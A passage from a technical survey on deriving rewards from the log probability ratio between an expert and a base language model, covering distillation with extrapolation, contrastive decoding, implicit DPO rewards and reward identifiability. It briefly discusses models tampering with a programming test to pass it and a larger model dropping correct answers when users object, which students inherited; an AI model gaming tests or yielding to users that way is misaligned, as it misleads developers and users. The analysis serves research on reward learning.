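λ(token) = 1 + γ · c, where c = exp(−(u − log u − 1)/0.007)

and u is the expert's probability for the token divided by the current student's. If the two agree, c is 1. If the expert's probability is 10% higher, c is about 0.5, and if it is 50% higher, c is about one in a million. Extrapolation therefore affects almost exclusively tokens on which the student already nearly matches the expert, while the pull towards the expert continues everywhere. The factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, shrinks when the remaining ratios in a batch are large.

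In a set-up similar to Yang and colleagues', REOPD scored 47.66% in mathematics, compared with 47.47% for a fixed λ of 1.25 and 46.28% for ordinary distillation. Its lead over the fixed λ was 7 answers out of 3,840. One control run with the extra push set to zero, which should make it identical to ordinary distillation, scored 46.48%. That score differs from ordinary distillation's by about as much as REOPD's differs from the fixed λ's.

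The difference was clearer in programming. A fixed λ of 1.25 scored 61.72%, below ordinary distillation's 62.55%, although Yang and colleagues had found an improvement at this value. The best fixed value, 1.5, scored 63.60%, and REOPD reached 63.45% without a search. REOPD's main practical benefit is that developers don't have to tune λ for each subject. The token weights matter most. Without them, the mathematics score fell to 43.39%, but replacing the adjustable γ with a well-chosen constant made no difference. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, the weights measure agreement, so they cannot detect a mistake that the student and expert share.

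Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed λ of 1.25 more widely in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, using the student's starting version as the base. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Expert | Student | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B | 42.87 | 47.08 |
| Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 1.7B | 43.15 | 44.97 |
| Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | 62.79 | 67.10 |
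| Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 8B | 65.74 | 67.04 |
| MiMo 7B | Qwen3 1.7B | 50.65 | 44.40 |

Extrapolation helped with every Qwen3 expert but did serious harm with MiMo, which belongs to a different model family. We would expect this from the argument for reward correction, because when the expert and the base come from different families, the ratio includes every difference between those families. Using MiMo's own earlier version as the base would have tested this explanation, but Fang and colleagues did not try it.

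They measured the log ratio between the 4-billion-parameter expert and the student before training. Its average size was 1.23 on style tokens, such as "let's", "finally" and formatting marks, and 0.35 on mathematical tokens. Mathematical tokens were about eight times as common, so they carried more weight in total. But the push on each style token was on average 3.5 times as strong, and extrapolation strengthens it.

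Fang and colleagues' own method sets the size of each update using a different pair, the current student and its pretrained version, and uses the expert only to check the update's direction. It beat both ordinary distillation and extrapolation in all five settings. When they removed the expert check, accuracy fell to zero on all six benchmarks, and every answer shrank to between 5 and 13 tokens. Because the model in training is the numerator of the ratio, each update strengthens whatever that model has come to favour, which then earns a larger reward in the next round. Using a fixed expert as the numerator avoids this loop.

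### Writing training data for a larger model

All these methods run the expert throughout the student's training. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) instead uses a pair of small models once, to write answers that a larger model then learns from. The base is a 3-billion-parameter chat model, and the expert is the same model after DPO on ranked pairs of its own answers.

1. At each position, discard the tokens that the expert considers much less likely than its top choice.
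2. Choose among the rest with the score (1 − α) · log[expert/base] + α · log expert.
3. Fine-tune the larger model on the finished answers.
4. Let the fine-tuned model answer the same prompts, and train it with DPO to prefer the small pair's answers to its own.

The scoring rule, called contrastive decoding, is a form of extrapolation. Its score, log expert − (1 − α) · log base, is α times the extrapolated log-probability for λ = 1/α. The best results came with α between 0.3 and 0.5, so λ was between 2 and 3.3, much higher than in distillation. Discarding improbable tokens first probably makes these values safe, because it removes rare tokens with a huge ratio of expert to base probability.

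The scores below are average win rates, in percent, on two tests of following instructions.

| Training of the larger model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Imitate the expert's ordinary answers | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Imitate the contrastive answers (step 3) | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Add preference training (step 4) | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Imitating the expert's ordinary answers barely helped, so nearly all of the improvement came from contrasting the expert with the base model. The final Qwen model also scored far above the small expert's 37.8. Each larger model's score changed by less than one point on seven tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

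Step 4 has the same risk as size labels. The preferred answer always comes from one source and the rejected answer from another, so a model could learn to recognize the source instead of the better answer. The paper argues that fine-tuning on the contrastive answers first makes the two sources similar, which should reduce this risk, but it doesn't measure how easily a classifier could still tell them apart. The main comparison also omits a large model tuned directly on ranked pairs of its own answers, the obvious alternative for anyone who can rank them.

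### Why implicit rewards can judge new text badly

Developers had noticed that the implicit reward of a DPO-tuned model often ranks new answers less accurately than a reward model with a separate scoring head, like the one on the GPT-5-Chat discriminator. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why. They trained both kinds of reward model from the same language model, with the same comparisons and Bradley–Terry loss, so the two differed only in how they computed the reward.

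Their explanation is that the implicit reward depends more on the exact words. A scoring head works on the network's internal representation of the whole answer, a list of numbers h that tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. If training changes only the head, one update on a comparison changes the reward of a new answer in proportion to

h(new) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)].

A new answer that resembles the preferred one therefore gains, even if it shares no words with it.

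The implicit reward for a response rises only if the probability of its exact tokens rises, and raising the probability of one token lowers the total probability of the others. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Yes" 40% of the time and "Sure" 30% of the time, and training raises the internal score of "Yes" by one point. "Yes" rises to 64%, and "Sure" falls to 18%. The implicit reward for "Sure" is then log(0.18/0.30), or about −0.5, although the two words mean the same here.

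Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. They assume that the representations stay fixed, every training answer is a single token, and both kinds of reward model can fit the training data. The implicit reward is then never more than 50% accurate on pairs of tokens absent from training. For one-token answers, the difference in log-probability between two tokens depends only on those tokens' weights in the output layer, so training on other tokens doesn't change it. The model with a scoring head can still rank unseen tokens correctly if their representations separate good answers from bad ones.

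Real answers are longer and real training changes the representations, so the effect has to be tested experimentally. Razin and colleagues ran a small test with four language models, in which the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were reworded, the scoring head was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the implicit reward almost always reversed the ranking, as the example of "Yes" and "Sure" suggests.

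They then used two ordinary datasets and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Scoring head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
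| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The scoring head was better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. Its advantage disappeared when the subject changed, and after training on chat, the implicit reward was 10 points better at judging mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this reversal, so the exact-words account explains only part of the difference.

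They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit rewards do worse because the same model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to its start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the scoring head, although its language model could not produce a single correct route. This is possible because the reward depends on the ratio of the two models' probabilities. If training raises a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to ten in a billion, the reward rises by 2.3, but the model will still almost never write that answer. Removing the base model from the reward did not close the gap, and neither did giving the scoring head the representations of intermediate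 tokens.

The criticism applies most directly to using the probability ratio between a DPO-tuned model and its starting model to rank or filter other models' answers. It applies less to contrastive decoding, whose expert also comes from DPO, because there the ratio is used to choose among tokens to which the expert assigns high probability. Kim and colleagues' reward model and the discriminators trained against GPT-5-Chat have scoring heads, so they are the type that does better in this comparison when only the wording changes.

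In on-policy distillation, by contrast, Yang and colleagues' experts learned from checked answers rather than preferences. With λ = 1, the ratio does not have to predict quality, because a student that maximises it becomes the expert. Extrapolation loses this guarantee because it uses the ratio to predict what would be better than the expert. The ratio still depends on exact tokens there, and the large values that Fang and colleagues found on "let's" and "finally" suggest that wording can distort it even without preference training.

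## What the approach assumes about the two models

A log density ratio exists for any two models that can produce the same outputs, but it measures something people want only if further assumptions hold. Nuti and colleagues state two of these assumptions. The first, which is stricter than necessary, is that the base model generates trajectories without regard to the reward. The second is that the expert's trajectories are optimal under an unknown reward r.

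### A base that already pursues the reward

Suppose that both models started from the same distribution p(x) and moved towards higher rewards by different amounts:

base(x) = p(x) · exp(α₁ · r(x)) / Z₁ and expert(x) = p(x) · exp(α₂ · r(x)) / Z₂.

The numbers α₁ and α₂ set how strongly each model favours the reward. Dividing one formula by the other cancels p(x), and taking the logarithm gives

log[expert(x)/base(x)] = (α₂ − α₁) · r(x) + constant.

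The ratio therefore ranks outputs exactly as r does whenever α₂ is larger than α₁. α₁ does not have to be 0, so the base model can already favor outputs with high reward. The simulated robot experiments relied on this, because their base models learned from recordings of agents that were already trying to run.

The gap between the two strengths still matters in practice. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 3, the ratio is 2r plus a constant. If α₁ is 2.9 instead, the ratio is only 0.1r plus a constant, and small errors in either model could easily outweigh the reward term. If the supposed expert has a lower strength than the base model (α₂ < α₁), the ratio ranks everything in reverse order.

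If the base model optimizes a reward r₁ and the expert optimizes a different reward r₂, the same algebra gives r₂ − r₁. For example, a delivery robot's base model might lose one point per minute, while the expert loses one point per minute and five per collision. The difference is then only the collision penalty. Steering the base model with it works well because the base model already favors fast deliveries. But a new robot trained on the difference alone would get the highest possible reward by staying in the depot.

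The two models must start from the same distribution. If they start from different distributions p₁ and p₂, the ratio gains the term log[p₂(x)/p₁(x)], which has nothing to do with either reward. Yang and colleagues remove this term by using the expert's own earlier version as the base.

In the maze experiments, the base model instead represented a mixture of trips to many destinations, so the ratio reflects how likely a trip was to be heading for the expert's goal. Nuti and colleagues generated the base and expert trips with the same procedure, which means an exact ratio would identify the destination without measuring how efficiently the ball got there.

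### Places the base never goes

The ratio is infinite for an output that the expert produces and the base never does. Strictly speaking, this doesn't happen with language models, because they give every token some probability, but very small probabilities are hard to estimate. Suppose the expert gives an answer a probability of 0.1. The reward is 4.6 if the base gives it 0.001 and 6.9 if the base gives it 0.0001. In 10,000 samples from the base, an answer with a probability of 0.0001 would appear once on average, but 37% of the time it would not appear at all. The reward is therefore least certain for behaviour that is new in the expert, which is often the behaviour a developer most wants to capture.

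The data do not constrain the reward in regions that neither model's samples cover, so a trained network's output there depends on how it happens to extrapolate. The frozen discriminator failed in such a region when it rewarded a student distilled from GPT-5-Chat for longer and longer answers.

### Differences nobody intended

Even with perfect estimates and full overlap, the ratio includes every difference between the expert and the base. For example, if the expert is both more accurate and more long-winded, the ratio reflects both differences.

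| Answer | Base | Expert | Log density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Long and correct | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 |

The two correct answers are equally good, but the long one's reward is 1.10 higher. The ratio that sets the reward has two parts. The share of correct answers rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which adds log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, to the reward for any correct answer. Among correct answers, the share of long ones rises from 40% to 67%. This adds 0.51 to the long answer's reward and subtracts 0.59 from the short one's, which cancels the short answer's reward for being correct.

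Optimising the ratio harder strengthens both tendencies. With β = 0.5, the best model gives the short answer 14% of the time, the long one 85% and the wrong one 1%. Accuracy rises from the expert's 90% to 99%, so a developer who measured only accuracy would consider the result a success.

A better-matched base would remove the problem. If the base were wrong half the time but had the same length preference as the expert, it would give the two correct answers probabilities of 1/6 and 1/3, and the wrong one 1/2. Both correct answers would then have a reward of 0.59 and the wrong one −1.61. The maze models were nearly this well matched because the researchers changed only the destinations. Models of different sizes are much less well matched, as the formatting and length cues in size-labelled answers showed.

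### Ability and preference

In the table, the base model gives the wrong answer half the time. The ratio is −1.61 whether its training favoured wrong answers or it is unable to work out the right one.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studied this problem for people. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

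They prove that behaviour alone puts no restriction on the reward. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Other explanations fit just as well:

- The person has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action actually taken and plans perfectly.
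- The person has the opposite of the true reward and a planner that makes everything as bad as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not rule out these contrived ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any valid explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The contrived explanations add only a few lines to that program, so they are among the simplest possible. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds only a few lines, so an explanation with the true reward is about as simple as one with its opposite.

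The proof assumes a programming language that can express these few operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments for the further claim that an accurate account of human preferences and biases is much more complex, and they call this claim a conjecture. They conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or a plausible reward, and that observation cannot supply these assumptions.

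Adding a second model does not remove the difficulty by itself, because for any reward function, some pair of planners would produce both models' behaviour. It helps to label one model the expert and require it to earn a higher average reward than the base model. This requirement rules out a reward of zero everywhere, and the true reward and its opposite cannot both meet it. It is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, and the person who chose the models supplies it.

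The assumption is too weak to rule out the explanation that whatever the expert does is right. The log density ratio is a version of that explanation, with the base's log density subtracted from the expert's. It treats the expert as a perfect optimiser, so it gives a positive reward to any mistake that the expert makes more often than the base does.

Confusing ability with preference is often harmless for a developer who only wants better answers, since penalising wrong arithmetic, for example, is useful whatever caused it. It does harm when the weaker model behaves well only because it is unable to behave badly. Suppose a small model passes a programming test by tampering with it in 1% of attempts, because it rarely finds a way, and a large model does so in 5%. The ratio then gives tampering a reward of log 5, or 1.61 points, even if both models would tamper equally often when they found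 a way. The confusion also matters to an auditor who treats the reward as evidence of what a model was trained to favour.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Some ambiguity about the reward remains even when the observer knows exactly how the expert plans. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward leave the data unchanged, however much data there is. The results cover agents that pursue total reward plus a bonus for varying their actions, which is close to the KL-penalised objective J with a uniform base.

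Watching such an agent's complete policy leaves two kinds of change undetected. One is potential shaping, which adds

γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for every step. Here Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run the added terms cancel except for the one that belongs to the starting state, which no action can change. The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, then paying 1 in both states produces the same behaviour as paying 2 in A and 0 in B. An observer who sees only trajectories also learns nothing about the reward for steps the agent cannot reach.

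Someone who wants the best policy for the same environment can use any of the compatible rewards, because they all lead to that policy. For a chatbot whose whole answer counts as one action, potential shaping just adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to a given prompt.

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues holds however strongly the agent favours reward. If a weaker agent has the same reward, environment and discount factor as the stronger one, the same changes to the reward go undetected with either agent, so observing both does not narrow the set of possible rewards. A base model does provide an estimate of the starting distribution p(x). Without it, the observer has to assume a distribution, and everything that p(x) made likely looks like part of the reward. For text, this includes grammar, common phrases and much else that good and bad answers share.

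### What would narrow the possibilities

An observer can learn about the reward from a weaker agent when the observer knows how much weaker that agent is. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024), the observer sees one optimal expert and at least one weaker one, and knows an upper limit ξ on how far each weaker expert's results fall short.

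The simplest example has a state in which the optimal expert takes action A₁ and the weaker expert takes A₂. The optimal expert's choice implies that r(A₁) is at least r(A₂), and the limit means that r(A₁) − r(A₂) is at most ξ. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ξ is 0.1, the limit rules out 81% of the combinations of rewards that the optimal expert alone would allow. The limit restricts only actions that the weaker expert takes and the optimal one does not. If ξ is as large as the biggest possible total reward, the limit rules out no reward functions.

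*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh et al., 2026) drops the assumption that the expert is optimal. It sets a limit on how far each demonstrator can fall short of optimal, then keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Demonstrators with different strengths can jointly determine the right behaviour even if none of them is close to optimal.

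They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They scored the truly optimal policy under the learned reward and measured how far it fell short of the highest possible total, so zero is perfect. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard maximum-entropy method, which gives higher rewards to more frequent actions, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because most demonstrators made the same mistakes at most shortcuts. A log density ratio can also reward a mistake if the expert makes it more often than the base model does.

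A second test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the scorer and five demonstrators that could each use one arithmetic tool. With all five demonstrators, the method ranked a correct sequence of tool calls above one with a small error 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method did so 32% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

Many rewards respect all the limits, including one that gives everything the same score. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore choose the reward that most separates the demonstrators' average reward from that of a policy known to be much worse, and they suggest using a pretrained language model as this base model. The limits are harder to get. When they are unknown, the paper recommends treating them as settings to tune, which requires some other measure of success.

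Changing the environment can narrow down the possible rewards further than adding a weaker agent. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that the behaviour of two agents with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant if their discount factors or environment dynamics differ suitably. A shaping term built with γ = 0.9 cancels for an agent that discounts by 0.9, but generally not for one that discounts by 0.5, so the second agent's behaviour reveals it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the case where only the discount factor differs. The base and expert models in the maze and robot tests shared an environment, so they could not provide this kind of evidence.

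Some pairs of models come with good evidence of a common goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) considers an observer who watches one agent learn and looks for the reward that explains each change in its policy. Two versions of a model saved during a single training run are such a pair. They share a starting point and a training reward, so it is much safer to assume a common p(x) for them than for two unrelated models.

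### Learning from the expert alone

If the base only supplies p(x), a researcher who is willing to assume p(x) may not need a second trained model. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, do this for robots with a system called EnergyFlow. They assume that the expert chooses action a in state s with probability

expert(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s).

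Q is the soft Q-function. It gives the total reward the expert can expect after taking the action and behaving optimally from then on, including the bonus for varied actions. The temperature α sets how much the expert varies its choices. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to the action removes Z(s), which does not depend on the action:

gradient of log expert(a | s) = (1/α) · gradient of Q(s, a).

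The left-hand side is the score that a diffusion model learns from demonstrations. EnergyFlow trains a network to output a single number, the energy, and uses the negative gradient of the energy as the score. This ensures that the score is the gradient of a scalar function, and the negative energy equals Q/α plus an unknown constant for each state.

This is still a log density ratio, with a base that chooses all actions equally often. Such a base is reasonable for a robot arm with a few bounded controls. For images or text, it would produce noise, so nearly all of the reward would reflect whether the output looks like a normal picture or sentence.

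Ji and colleagues trained new agents on the recovered reward in two simulated robot-arm tasks. When the reward was the raw energy, the agents stopped improving early. The researchers then subtracted the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state, so that the reward measured only how much better an action was than its alternatives. With this correction, agents did nearly as well as those trained on a detailed hand-written reward. On one task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, they succeeded in 95.3% of attempts. Success fell to 72.6% when the researchers read the energy at a much higher noise level, where it no longer describes clean actions. Adding the task's own success signal gave the best results, so the recovered reward lacked some useful information.

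Ji and colleagues attribute the improvement to the corrected reward depending on movement between states, but their formula compares actions within one state and never uses the next state. A simpler explanation is that the correction removes most of the arbitrary offset that made some states look better than others.

Chen and colleagues go a step further in their loop-free method and recover a reward for each step. They do this by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q:

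r = Q(s, a) − γ · V(next state).

The unknown offset b(s) enters this formula through both Q and V. It adds b(s) − γ · b(next state) to the reward, which is potential shaping with Φ = −b. By the result of Skalse and colleagues, the expert's behaviour cannot determine which offset is right. Chen and colleagues choose the one that keeps the implied rewards small, and they set the value of final states to zero. This convention is sensible, but it is an assumption about the reward that doesn't come from the demonstrations.

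The convention suited the six tasks tested, which included mazes, kitchen chores and block pushing. The recovered reward had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true reward, and an average rank correlation of 0.85. The best averages among eight other methods were 0.69 and 0.76. Performance declined with half or a quarter as many demonstrations, because the method learns the shape of Q from actions close to the expert's.

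### Why a Q-function does not carry over to new dynamics

A Q-function includes the consequences of an action, so it depends on how the environment responded during training. Suppose a robot stands at a fork where neither move earns an immediate reward. One step later, the left path reaches a bridge and a reward of 10, and the right path reaches a road and a reward of 5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, Q is 9 for going left and 4.5 for going right.

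Suppose the bridge now closes. The true reward has not changed, and an agent that plans with it will learn to go right. An agent rewarded according to the old Q-function would still go left, collecting 9 points at the fork and 10 for each attempt to cross. EnergyFlow's correction would not help, because it compares the same two values, and going left still scores 4.5 points more.

Chen and colleagues remove most of this dependence by subtracting the future. Some remains because their reward network receives only the current state and action, so it learns the average of b(next state) under the old dynamics. If the dynamics change, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the reward can favour the wrong action.

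Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for rewards that may depend on the next state. In the earlier example, the action led to A and B equally often, so a reward of 1 in both states had the same average as a reward of 2 in A and 0 in B. If the action now leads to A 90% of the time, the averages are 1 and 1.8. In general, wherever the dynamics have changed, for any values we choose for actions in the new environment, some reward produces those values and still fits the old data perfectly. No method that works from a Q-function can rule this out from data alone. The result does not apply if the reward is known to depend only on the current state and action.

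These theorems concern guarantees. A learned reward may still transfer well in a particular case, but neither paper tested this. Chen and colleagues trained agents on the recovered reward and evaluated them in the original environments. Ji and colleagues changed the robots' starting positions, but those trials tested the imitation policy, not new agents trained on the reward.

### What the methods do without

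Fitting a reward to two models generally requires no human labels. The models can have different designs, but gradient alignment requires them to share a sample space and noising process, and computing the ratio token by token requires them to share a set of tokens.

Nor does the fitting require a simulator, but training a new agent on the finished reward usually requires an environment to act in.

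### Where the judgment came from

The absence of labels at this stage means that human judgment, or a reward that somebody specified, entered earlier.

| Pair of models | Source of the judgment |
|---|---|
| Maze planners | Researchers picked a goal for each expert |
| Robot planners | The expert recordings came from agents trained on the true reward |
| Stable Diffusion and its safer sampler | People wrote the list of unwanted terms |
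| Small image and video models before and after tuning | Tuning used predictors of human preference and automatic checks |
| Mathematics and programming models before and after reinforcement learning | Training used problems with checkable answers |
| Smaller students and GPT-5-Chat | OpenAI's training shaped the expert, and researchers chose it as the teacher |
| Smaller and larger chat models | Developers tuned both models and trusted that the larger one was better |

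In the first five rows, someone could already compute a reward or state a rule for what counted as better. The two models contain that information in another form. Learning a reward from them is useful when the original reward is no longer available, is slow to compute or applies only to finished outputs, but it does not produce a new standard of quality.

The last two rows depend more on trust. A single decision about which model is better sets the direction of every comparison, even on subjects nobody considered when making it. Benchmark scores can support that decision for mathematics without supporting it for honesty or safety. The larger Qwen model that helped students reason better also abandoned correct answers far more often when users objected, and the students learned to do the same. To catch such a case, a developer has to compare the two models' answers separately on each quality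 that matters, using a judge or test that does not assume the expert is better.
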